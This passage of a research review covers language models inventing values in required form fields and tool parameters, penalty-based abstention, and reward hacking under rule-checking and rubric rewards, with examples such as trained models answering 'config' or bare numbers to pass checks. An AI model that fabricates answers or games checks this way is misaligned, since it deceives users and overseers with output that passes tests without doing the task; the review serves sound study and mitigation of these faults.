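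Gemma 4 e4B is the next clearest case, rising from 65% in prose to 100% with required fields. But its rate was already 92% in JSON with an escape value, so most of the increase came with the switch to JSON rather than the loss of the escape value. The comparison between prose and JSON also mixes two scoring methods, an AI judge and a program.

The result for GPT-5.5 is too large to be an accident of small samples, with 95% confidence intervals of 0% to 13% for prose and 91% to 100% for required fields. Those intervals don't show whether the result holds for other kinds of document. One independent researcher generated all the items from templates, and they cover two situations in English. Usman accessed the commercial models, which newer ones have since replaced, through coding tools that may add hidden instructions.

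Usman also argues that resistance to such forms comes from training rather than model size, since the smallest Claude model refused, the middle one fabricated and the largest mostly refused. This is plausible, but three models from one company are weak evidence, and the nine open models provide no further evidence because they all scored 100%.

### A partial replication with real documents

The closest thing to an independent replication is a preregistered study by Barali and Paudel, which used 558 real documents, including emails, receipts, job advertisements and medical case reports. They knew how many items each document contained and asked models for lists of at least 1, 3 or 5 items. One email contained a single request, but the schema required at least three. Qwen3.5-9B returned the request, an unrelated sentence from the email and the sign-off.

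The table gives pooled results for eight open models. The middle column covers documents with fewer items than the minimum of 3 or 5. The last column covers documents with no items and a minimum of 1, the condition closest to PhantomFill.

| Rule | Lists with too many entries | Lists with an entry when the document had none |
|---|---|---|
| no minimum | 34.5% | 34.9% |
| minimum in the prompt | 55.4% | 42.3% |
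| the same, plus a line allowing fewer | 31.0% | 31.8% |
| minimum enforced by the decoder | 90.1% | 82.4% |
| the same, with "N/A" allowed | 51.0% | 30.0% |

High rates are expected under enforcement because the decoder makes a short list almost impossible. In the last row, allowing "N/A" brought the rate for empty documents below the rate with no minimum. In PhantomFill, by contrast, open models never used the escape value under enforced decoding for the fields that mattered. One likely reason for the difference is that Barali and Paudel's prompt also told the models when to use "N/A". Model size may matter too, because their two smallest models barely used it and still padded 90% and 83% of their lists when documents had too few items.

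When the prompt set a minimum number of entries, about 63% of the extra entries came from the document but were in the wrong place, and about 30% were invented, though the second figure is less certain. Nearly half of the extra entries would pass a check that their text appears in the source. PhantomFill could only detect invented entries because its inputs contained nothing to copy.

When Qwen3.5-9B returned a list below the minimum and the software sent back the validation error, retrying raised the share of these lists with too many entries from 10% to 69%. Many of the short lists had been correct before the retry. Letting the same model reason before it answered raised its padding rate under a prompted minimum from about 45% to more than 80%. In 88% to 89% of its padded outputs, the reasoning included a statement that the document had too few items.

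The minimum clearly caused the increase. It added no entries when a document already held enough items, and a maximum in the same place barely changed the share of lists with too many entries. But Barali and Paudel tested no commercial models, so Usman's experiment is still the only evidence for the sharp change in GPT-5.5.

### Missing tool parameters

When a model calls a software tool, such as a flight search, it fills in the tool's parameters. Le Jeune and colleagues tested 17 models on requests that left out a parameter, included extra information or needed a conversion. On average across the models, accuracy fell most when a parameter was missing, because the models tended to invent it and make the call anyway.

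An invented parameter can be harder to notice than an invented sentence, because the user may see only the tool's result. One of the conversion tasks asked for Argentinian restaurants within 2.8 kilometres of Kumbo, a town in Cameroon. The tool needed coordinates, and the sample answer gave a point about 260 kilometres from the town.

Fields that accept free text can also lead a model to invent answers. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a factory assistant whose tools accepted any text as the name of a machine. Asked about faults at the bonding station, the model searched for "BOND-1", which did not exist. The search found nothing, and the model reported that the station's quality was excellent. In a controlled test with 72 tool calls, it invented 43% of the identifiers. A closed list of the factory's real stations would rule out this error, as long as it also had an entry for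 "no such station". Closed lists are often safer than free text, except when the true answer is missing from the list, which makes them dangerous.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a disaster-relief task that required models to check available resources, but the researchers had removed the tool for doing so. Gemini 3 Flash invented the results without calling any tool. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 pointed out that the tool was missing, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to continue. Here GPT-5.5 could say in ordinary words that something was missing, much as it did in PhantomFill's prose format.

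### Why a guess can beat a blank

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models make confident false statements partly because most tests reward guessing. If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, while "I don't know" scores 0. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday has an expected score of 1/365. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its scale suggests that "I don't know" may score below an answer with invented details.

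Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs *L* points. The expected score of a guess is then

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*),

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make a guess worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*, the penalty should be *t*/(1 − *t*). (For 75%, the 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
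|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A blank scores 0 in every column. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests assistants that answer from a collection of documents. Its penalty for a wrong answer is 4, so an assistant should answer only if it is at least 80% likely to be right.

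Benchmarks affect models indirectly, through developers who use the scores to choose data, methods and models. Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward has a more direct effect, because the same arithmetic determines which answers training makes more likely.

This theory fits the models that fabricated freely in prose better than it fits GPT-5.5, which hardly ever did. For a required field, the arithmetic needs one more term. Suppose an answer that breaks the format costs *F* points. With no escape value, the only honest option scores −*F*, and guessing is better whenever

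*p* > (*L* − *F*) / (1 + *L*).

With *L* = 3 and *F* = 0, a guess needs a 75% chance of being right. With *F* = 1 it needs only 50%, and if the penalty for a broken format equals the penalty for a wrong answer, any guess is worth making. An escape value such as "unknown" brings *F* back to zero, because the model can decline to answer without breaking the format. Usman similarly suggests that developers train models to treat following a schema as a hard rule and declining to answer as a mild preference. No experiment has yet tested this explanation by training the same model with different values of *F*.

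### Training a model to abstain

One easy remedy is to state the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, using four models and 4,326 factual questions. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's average score was 0.05 without the scoring rule in the prompt and 0.18 with it. Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

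In the same experiment, a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a more reliable system. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. Without a stated rule, this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42% but raised its score with a penalty of 1 from 0.05 to 0.28.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that models responded even less to a stated penalty. They gave 11 models questions in school mathematics, medicine and science, with penalties as high as 100. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, while more than 10% of their answers were wrong. The kind of question may explain part of the difference, since a model can always work out some answer to a mathematics problem but may have no information about an obscure date.

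Mohamadi and colleagues then put the penalty into training. A correct answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer cost λ. These are the results for a 4-billion-parameter model on hard mathematics problems:

| Penalty λ | Correct | Wrong | Other, mostly "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 88.6% | 11.4% | near zero |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | about 34% |

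A penalty of 1 nearly halved the wrong answers and reduced correct ones by only about one point. The larger penalty reduced correct answers much more. On logic puzzles, a smaller model trained with a penalty of 20 stopped answering altogether. With a penalty of 10, the model at one point abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles, and the method would have looked like a failure if training had stopped then. That rate later fell to about 10%, while the model still abstained on nearly all the hard puzzles.

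Training one model and setting its caution in the prompt worked poorly. When Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty during training and stated it each time, the model's abstention rate moved by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 between separately trained models. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without severe losses, particularly in larger models.

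These methods need somebody to know which answers are right. That is easy in mathematics but harder for an incident report, where a cause that looks invented may be confirmed a month later.

### What an escape value costs

Adding "unknown" to a closed list takes one line of schema, and it stopped GPT-5.5 from inventing answers. Other models used it less. In PhantomFill, the escape utilization rate was 91% for Opus, 42% for Haiku and 10% for Sonnet. Usman says the open models all ignored the escape value, although Gemma 4 26B used it in 40% of its answers.

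Tests with multiple-choice questions show a similar range. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) removed the correct option and told models that "none" was an acceptable answer. The eleven models still chose a wrong option in 12% to 97.5% of cases. Even the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, answered 17% to 54% of the unanswerable questions across six benchmarks.

A model can also use an escape value too often. When Barali and Paudel added a line saying fewer items were fine, the share of true items the lists missed rose to 24.3%, compared with 17.0% when there was no minimum. Training can cause the same fault on a larger scale, as when the reward model led two small models to leave most ordinary factual questions unanswered. PhantomFill's support tickets with transcripts don't test for this, because the models had to fill in every field.

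An escape value such as "unknown" is more useful when the answer is often missing. Suppose nobody found the cause in 20 of 100 incidents. Without an escape value, the forms would contain 20 invented causes. With an escape value, the model might enter "unknown" for 15 of those 20 incidents, but also for 4 of the 80 with a known cause. That would prevent 15 false causes and lose 4 true ones, which would be worthwhile for most companies. If only one incident in 100 lacked a cause, the same error rates would prevent less than one false cause on average and lose about five true ones.

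The way people score a form also affects this trade-off. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for business documents, counts an empty entry as correct when the document has no value for that field and counts an invented value as an error. This removes the incentive to fill fields that should be blank. But if the document does have a value, an empty entry and a wrong one score the same, so a model that can't read a figure still scores best by guessing. Another benchmark, also called *ExtractBench* (2026), records omissions and inventions separately, because an omission loses true information while an invention can pass false information on to other systems.

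Some designs combine an escape value with a check. *Prober.ai* (2026) describes a tool that generates questions for students about their essays. Its schema requires every field, but the fields for quotations from the essay may be null, and the server drops any quotation that doesn't match the essay exactly. This check prevents invented quotations but doesn't test whether real ones are relevant, so it would miss most of the padding in Barali and Paudel's lists.

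Before relying on its form, a company can test it with old incident reports that state the cause. It can copy each report, delete every sentence that reveals the cause from the copy, and run both versions through the model. The originals show how often the model enters "unknown" when the report gives the cause, and the edited copies show how often it invents a cause when the report doesn't.

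## Rules a program can check, and answers that ignore the question

A rule such as "include exactly five numbers" leaves plenty of room for a good answer, unlike the root-cause field, but a program that only counts the numbers will also pass a useless answer. Researchers have built benchmarks from such rules, and developers have used the benchmarks' checks as training rewards.

### Benchmarks that check only the rules

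*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the best-known of these benchmarks. Each of its 541 requests includes one or more rules from a list of 25 types, such as a minimum number of words, a required keyword, a ban on commas or a title in double angle brackets. A short program checks each rule, because the researchers wanted to avoid human graders, who are slow and expensive, and AI judges, which may be biased. Rules picked at random can clash, as when one requires five paragraphs and another requires fewer than 20 words, so Zhou and colleagues removed illogical requests.

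The benchmark has a strict score and a loose one. For the loose score, the program also checks the response without its bold and italic marks, its first line or its last line, and passes it if any version meets the rule. This keeps a response from failing just because it opens with "Sure, here it is:", but it can also pass one that broke its word limit. In 2023, GPT-4 met every rule in 77% of the requests under strict scoring.

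By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that models had learned IFEval's 25 types of rule and not the general skill of following instructions. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, they introduced IFBench, which attaches 58 new types of rule to 300 requests based on real conversations. One rule is that the answer must contain two statements for every question it asks. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench.

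Neither benchmark checks whether the response answers the request. One of IFEval's examples asks who built the first artificial ice rink, where and when, and limits the response to fewer than 487 words. The sample answer is John Gamgee, London, 1876, but a response with the wrong person, city and year would also pass if it stayed under the limit.

This is harmless if people read the score only as a measure of rule-following. But in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) point out that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, measures instruction following only by the rules that models satisfy on IFBench.

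### From check to reward

A program that returns pass or fail can supply a training reward with almost no extra work. *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, describes using IFEval's program this way. A response earns 1 if it meets every rule and 0 otherwise. Pyatkin and colleagues instead add up a reward for each rule, so a response that meets three rules out of five still earns some reward.

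They started from a version of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, already trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The last column of the table gives the model's AlpacaEval score, which measures the quality of its ordinary answers.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| before | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| rule rewards | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| rule rewards and a reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

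Rewarding the model for following rules taught it to follow them very well, but its ordinary answers got worse. One prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its price to earn the most, and what it would then earn. The answer is 19.6 yuan a pot, for a profit of 10,404 yuan a day. The rules required at least 972 words, six highlighted sections, the word "interview" five times and four other keywords, including "shoulder". The trained model repeatedly wrote the keywords in bold without mentioning flowers.

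To correct this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model. A response that had received any reward for following the rules gained a point if the reward model scored it above a threshold near the average, and lost half a point otherwise. This restored most of the AlpacaEval score but lost about three-quarters of the gain on IFBench.

Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDECORATOR*, tried to measure these shortcuts. A model asked for a blog post title in double angle brackets can pass the check by returning the word "title" in the brackets. Their "trip wires" are requests that invite such shortcuts, and a program searches the answers for copied placeholders, dummy list entries, pointless repetition and copied section markers. They kept this measure out of the reward, citing Goodhart's law, because training on it would teach the model to avoid detection.

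When the reward came only from scripts, the share of trip-wire requests that produced a shortcut rose as high as 66%. A version trained without a check on the purpose of the request scored 90.0% on IFEval despite a high rate of shortcuts, so the problem did not show in its benchmark score. Guo and colleagues then had an AI judge decide whether each answer served the purpose of the request, and rewarded only answers that passed both this check and the rules. They report that this lowered the shortcut rate from 14.5% to 7.6%.

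### Five numbers and no explanation

Yoon and colleagues asked whether the most capable models have the same fault. They scored each IFBench response in two ways. The benchmark's program checked whether it satisfied the rules, and three AI judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated its quality from 1 to 10 as an answer to the request alone. The researchers averaged the judges' ratings.

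Models that satisfied more rules tended to give worse answers. All the models tested both with and without the rules answered well without them, and those that satisfied the most rules lost the most quality when rules were added. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a full explanation in reply to one request and scored 9.33. When the request also required exactly five numbers, it wrote "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which the benchmark counts as a success even though it scored 2.00.

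Companies train their models differently, so a pattern across models can't show that rule rewards caused the decline. The OLMo 3 family allows a closer comparison because its developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. In all three pairs, the later version satisfied more rules and gave worse answers. But the reinforcement learning also covered other tasks.

Yoon and colleagues ran the training themselves on two small Qwen3 models, each with and without a reasoning stage, and on Tülu 3, using about 95,000 prompts with one to five rules each. Across the five set-ups, average rule satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while quality fell in every set-up, from an average of 4.51 to 2.96. This is *reward hacking*, in which training raises the reward while the answers get no better or get worse.

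In one case, a user asked for a list defining preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The original model gave the definitions but left out the marks. After training, the model put the marks in front of the four names but didn't define any of them.

### The term that the reward leaves out

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show what is missing from the reward. Write *x* for the request, *c* for the rules and *y* for an answer. The best answer is the one with the highest probability given both the request and the rules, *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*). The joint probability of the answer and the rules can be written in two ways:

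*p*(*y* | *x*, *c*) · *p*(*c* | *x*) = *p*(*c* | *y*, *x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*).

Dividing both sides by *p*(*c* | *x*) gives

*p*(*y* | *x*, *c*) = *p*(*c* | *y*, *x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*(*c* | *x*).

The denominator is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect which one is best. Taking logarithms, the best answer maximizes

log *p*(*c* | *y*, *x*) + log *p*(*y* | *x*).

The first term depends on whether the answer meets the rules, and the share of rules met is a reasonable stand-in for it. The second term, which rule rewards leave out, is how likely the answer would be if the request had no rules.

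If a program can check whether an answer meets the rules, *p*(*c* | *y*, *x*) is either 1 or 0. Using the formula then means discarding every answer that breaks a rule and choosing the most likely reply to the request from the rest. Without the second term, all the remaining answers score the same, so five bare numbers do as well as an explanation that contains five numbers, and they are easier to get right.

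The obvious repair is to add the second term to the reward. Yoon and colleagues estimate it with a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, which the training software already keeps in order to limit drift. For an answer of *n* tokens, they use the average log-probability per token,

ℓ(*y*) = (1/*n*) · Σ log π(*y*ₜ | *x*, earlier tokens),

where π is the frozen copy's probability for each token.

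Likelihood is only a proxy for quality, though, and repetition raises the average log-probability per token. Once a sentence has appeared several times, the next token is almost certain, so its log-probability is close to zero. Suppose the tokens in a 100-token answer have an average log-probability of −1.5. Adding 300 tokens of repetition that average −0.1 raises the overall average to −0.45, although the reader learns nothing more.

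Training produced almost exactly this result. With a bonus that grew with likelihood, the average log-likelihood of Qwen3-1.7B's answers rose from −1.50 to −0.68, and their length rose from 485 tokens to 1,677. Their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, even lower than with rule rewards alone. The bonus taught the model to pad its answers, although it did not directly reward length.

### A bonus with two bounds

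Yoon and colleagues propose CALIF, which rewards an answer for being likely enough but not for being as likely as possible. Before training, the original model answers each request twice, once with the rules and once without them. A frozen copy of the model then computes how likely each answer is given the request alone. The likelihood of the answer written with the rules sets a lower bound, ℓ₀, and the likelihood of the other sets an upper bound, ℓ₁. The reward for a new answer depends on where its likelihood falls relative to these bounds.

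| Likelihood of the new answer | Reward | Example: two rules met out of four |
|---|---|---|
| below ℓ₀ | share of rules met | 0.5 |
| from ℓ₀ to ℓ₁ | share of rules met, plus 0.1 if that share is above zero | 0.6 |
| above ℓ₁ | 0 | 0 |

An answer below ℓ₀ fits the request less well than what the model wrote under the same rules before training, so it gets no bonus. An answer above ℓ₁ is more predictable than the model's natural reply, which suggests repetition, so it earns nothing at all. Between the bounds the bonus is flat, and there is no incentive to push the likelihood higher. (If the bounds come out in the wrong order, the bonus disappears and the zero above ℓ₁ remains.)

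Across the five set-ups, CALIF raised average rule satisfaction from 26.98% to 34.64%, a little over two-fifths of the gain from rule rewards alone. Rule rewards alone lowered quality, but with CALIF it ended at 4.59, slightly above where it started. The tests on Qwen3-1.7B show what each bound contributes.

| Reward | Rules satisfied | Quality | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | 22.22% | 3.98 | 485 |
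| rules alone | 41.44% | 2.16 | 152 |
| rules and a direct likelihood bonus | 36.78% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67% | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78% | 4.01 | 550 |

Answers shrink without the lower bound, much as they do under rule rewards alone, and they grow and get somewhat worse without the upper bound. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model is no substitute. When Yoon and colleagues made it strong enough to bring quality back to 3.98, rule satisfaction was 23.00%, barely above the starting point.

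The benefit also carried over to three benchmarks that judge broader requirements, including content. CALIF improved on the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while rule rewards alone did so in 14. But the method can only hold a model to the quality of its original answers, and a score of 4.59 out of 10 is not high. If the original model answers a request badly, both bounds come from bad answers. Yoon and colleagues trained no model larger than 8 billion parameters, so nobody knows how well the method would work on the frontier models with the same fault.

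### Putting the content into the reward

A more direct remedy is to check what the answer contains. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark and a training set of requests for whole documents. One request is for an article on the Ice Hockey World Championships that follows a set outline. The history section must be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times and trace the event back to its first official tournament. A program checks the language and the keyword, and an AI judge checks the content.

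They compared this with IFTrain, the set of training rules that Pyatkin and colleagues released with IFBench, using Qwen2.5-7B as the starting model. IFTrain rewards answers only for following surface rules. With it, the median answer fell from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps and 18 after 390. When one prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911–1912 revolution, with no word used more than four times, the model answered "China" and got full marks. By the end, 38% of answers had fewer than 30 words and scored at least 0.8.

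With LIFT's training set, the median length stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no answer that short scored as high. The raw lengths aren't comparable, because a request for a document calls for more words than most questions. A version of LIFT's training set without outlines is a fairer comparison, because its rules look much like IFTrain's. Answers didn't collapse there either, but the requests were still for documents. The scoring also differed, since IFTrain gave almost no reward unless an answer met every rule, while LIFT gave partial credit.

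LIFT gives 10% of the score to following the outline and 90% to everything else. Goldstein and colleagues describe the 90% as content, but it also includes rules about language, capital letters and keywords. The tasks include roughly similar numbers of checkable and judged rules, so a document that meets only the checkable ones could earn around half the marks. The formula therefore doesn't support their claim that a document with perfect formatting but no meaningful content scores close to zero. High marks still require content, which may be enough to make one-word answers a poor strategy.

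The judge is also lenient. Goldstein and colleagues found that it accepted 45 of the 78 passages that people rejected. The training helped mostly with LIFT's own kind of task. It raised the model's score on the LIFT benchmark from 42% to 82%, but on AdvancedIF, an outside benchmark with criteria written by experts, the score rose by only 0.9 points. IFTrain lowered the AdvancedIF score by 1.8 points, so neither effect on that benchmark was large.

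In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) also split the checking between a program, which handles length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, which judges everything else, such as style. The reward is the average of the two results. They trained a version of Tülu 3 that had not yet been trained on preferences. Its IFEval score rose from 68.4 to 84.5 and its AlpacaEval score from 7.9 to 22.0. Pyatkin and colleagues had seen AlpacaEval scores fall, but their model started at 33.5, so its score had much more room to fall.

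With only the program's checks, the IFEval score reached just 74.7. This comparison is lopsided because that version ignored the rules that needed judgment, which were about 78% of the rules in the training data. The source of the rules may matter as much as the judge. Peng and colleagues had a model write rules that good existing answers already met, so a good answer under the rules was nearly always possible.

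### Rules for a section and rules for the whole text

LIFT's benchmark also compares rules that apply to one section with rules that apply to the whole text, as in IFEval and IFBench. These are average scores out of 1 for five of the 17 models.

| Model | Rules on sections | Rules on the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
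| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The strong models did worse with whole-text rules, although those tasks had only about a tenth as many rules. When Goldstein and colleagues looked only at tasks with ten rules or fewer, all but one of the models they compared scored lower on whole-text rules. GPT-5 nano's average is higher in the last column, probably because tasks with sections can have as many as 80 rules and its score fell steadily as the number of rules increased.

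One likely reason for the gap is that rules on the whole text can contradict each other, while rules on separate sections can't. LIFT's software avoids contradictions within each type of rule, but doesn't check one type against another. The prompts also listed section rules as bullet points under each heading but gave whole-text rules in running prose, which may be harder to follow. Goldstein and colleagues therefore haven't shown that scope alone causes the gap. It still makes sense to attach a rule to the part of a text that needs it. "Give two times in the timeline" suits an incident report much better than "include exactly two numbers", which would also stop the writer from saying how many customers lost service.

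### Is the lost quality the price of obedience?

Some rules are arbitrary, and obeying them makes a text worse. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet. They checked IFBench by hand to remove cases where a model could not satisfy both the request and the rule, but they concede that some of their rules may seem "unnatural or contrived".

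Yoon and colleagues had judges rate the quality of each answer against the request without its rules, so an oddity that the user had demanded could look like a mistake. Some of the decline in measured quality must therefore come from doing what the user asked.

It can't be the whole explanation, because quality also dropped, by 1.26 points on average, among responses that passed the rules both before and after training on rule rewards. One user asked for an explanation of a short piece of code, with no word repeated more than five times. The original model gave a sound explanation within the rule and scored 7. The trained model answered "config", which also passed, and scored 1. With CALIF, the quality of responses that passed both times changed by only +0.01 points, so generating a second response doesn't by itself explain the drop.

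For responses that failed the rule check before training and passed it afterwards, quality fell by 2.05 points with rule rewards and by 0.28 with CALIF. But CALIF moved fewer responses from failing to passing, and those may have involved the easier rules, so following the harder rules could well lower quality by more than 0.28 points.

Another experiment used rules that did not conflict with the request. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models problems in mathematics, code and multi-step question answering. Whenever a model solved a problem, they derived five rules from its correct answer, covering length, keywords, method, style and structure. They then gave the model the same problem with those rules added, all of which it could have met by repeating its earlier answer.

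Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 91% of the problems it had solved before, and GPT-4.1 mini solved 76%, but only 51% on code. Success mostly means a correct result, so a judge's taste can't explain the losses. Some failures, however, were correct solutions with a missing unit or the wrong format.

Any change to a prompt can make an answer worse, so Qi and colleagues also tested mathematics problems reworded at greater length without added rules. Averaged over the six models in that test, success was 94.6% with the longer wording and 89.4% with the rules. Around half of the loss in mathematics could therefore come from the change of wording, though Qi and colleagues call that drop negligible. The other half, about five percentage points, comes from the rules, even though they required nothing new.

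The models usually followed the rules themselves. In another mathematics test, with one to 16 required keywords, eight models met over 94% of the keyword rules on average but solved only 84% of the problems. Telling the six models in the wording test to prioritize the correct solution over the rules raised their average success rate only slightly, from 89.4% to 89.9%.

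## Rubrics used as rewards

A program can't check whether an incident report explains a failure correctly, but another model can attempt to. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, each training prompt comes with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. A model, the *verifier*, marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Because the criteria can cover content as well as form, a one-word answer such as "config" should no longer earn full marks.

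### From criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write the reward for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* as

*r*(*x*, *y*) = Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ(*x*, *y*) / Σ *w*ⱼ,

which is the weighted checklist score *S*(*y*) divided by its maximum. The verifier decides whether each *c*ⱼ is 1 or 0, and the division makes rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics.

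Paying experts to write a rubric for every prompt would cost too much, so Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models write them from reference answers. The rubrics cover about 40,000 questions in medicine and science and average 7.5 criteria each. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. In the reference answer, the full requirement is 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the recommended dose is only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast has its own risks.

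The table shows the rubric for this question, the weights the team used in training, and the marks for two invented answers. One explains everything at length but recommends 500 mEq. The other is only "About 150 mEq."

| Criterion | Weight | Long answer, wrong dose | Short answer, right dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| calculates the full requirement with the formula | 1.0 | met | not met |
| recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | 1.0 | not met | met |
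| explains why the patient gets only part at first | 0.7 | met | not met |
| shows the steps of the calculation | 0.7 | met | not met |
| uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | met | not met |
| says what the base deficit indicates | 0.3 | met | not met |
| mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | met | not met |
| Reward | | 0.81 | 0.19 |

The answer with the wrong dose scores more than four times as high as the one with the right dose. The last criterion is labeled "pitfall", the team's term for a mistake to avoid. But the mistake here is failing to mention something, so this criterion also rewards a longer answer.

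### The case for rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on rubric rewards, with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. For comparison, they trained the same model on a simpler reward, the verifier's overall rating of each answer from 1 to 10. The best rubric version scored up to 31% higher than the comparison model on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The GPQA-Diamond questions are multiple-choice with known answers, so the gain there can't come from learning to satisfy a rubric.

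The best version gave the verifier the whole rubric and asked for a single score instead of using the weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weights as sometimes "brittle". Much of the gain came from the reference answers. In a smaller test on HealthBench, plain ratings led to a score of 23.9%, ratings by a verifier that could see a reference answer led to 31.7%, and a rubric written from the reference answer led to 35.9%. Showing the verifier a reference answer, without a rubric, therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement.

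*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a related method. For each of 130,000 real requests, the researchers collected answers of varying quality from small models and had a larger model list the ways an answer could fail. These became a checklist of weighted yes-or-no questions. A judge scored two answers to each request against that request's checklist, with help from a program for items that one could check. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct directly on the preferred and rejected answers.

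| Source of the preferences | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| checklists | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| the same judge without checklists | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork, a reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |

InFoBench and FollowBench measure how well a model follows detailed instructions, and the other two use more ordinary requests. Checklists improved all four scores and the average on IFEval. The judge did much worse without checklists, so they helped. But the title overstates the result, because the reward model did better on both benchmarks that use ordinary requests.

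Rubrics can also supplement a reward that checks the final answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics in language models, describes criteria that penalize spurious steps in mathematical reasoning.

Early in the checklist experiments, the trained models sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. Such an overview covers every point on the list, but only superficially. The researchers then added a requirement to every checklist, with the highest possible weight: the answer must address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information, and in a suitable tone.

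### When the verifier gives credit by mistake

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished two reasons a rubric score can rise while answers get worse. The verifier may mark criteria wrongly, or the rubric may leave out something important. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions and compared the verifier's marks with marks from a panel of three stronger models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

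They trained the model in each subject once with a weak verifier and once with a strong one. The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used. On answers from the untrained model, it agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both subjects but costs much more to run.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the model had just gained credit. Their *exploitation rate* is

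(weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria).

If the model gains credit for criteria with a total weight of 100, and the panel unanimously rejects criteria with a weight of 39, the rate is 39%.

| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

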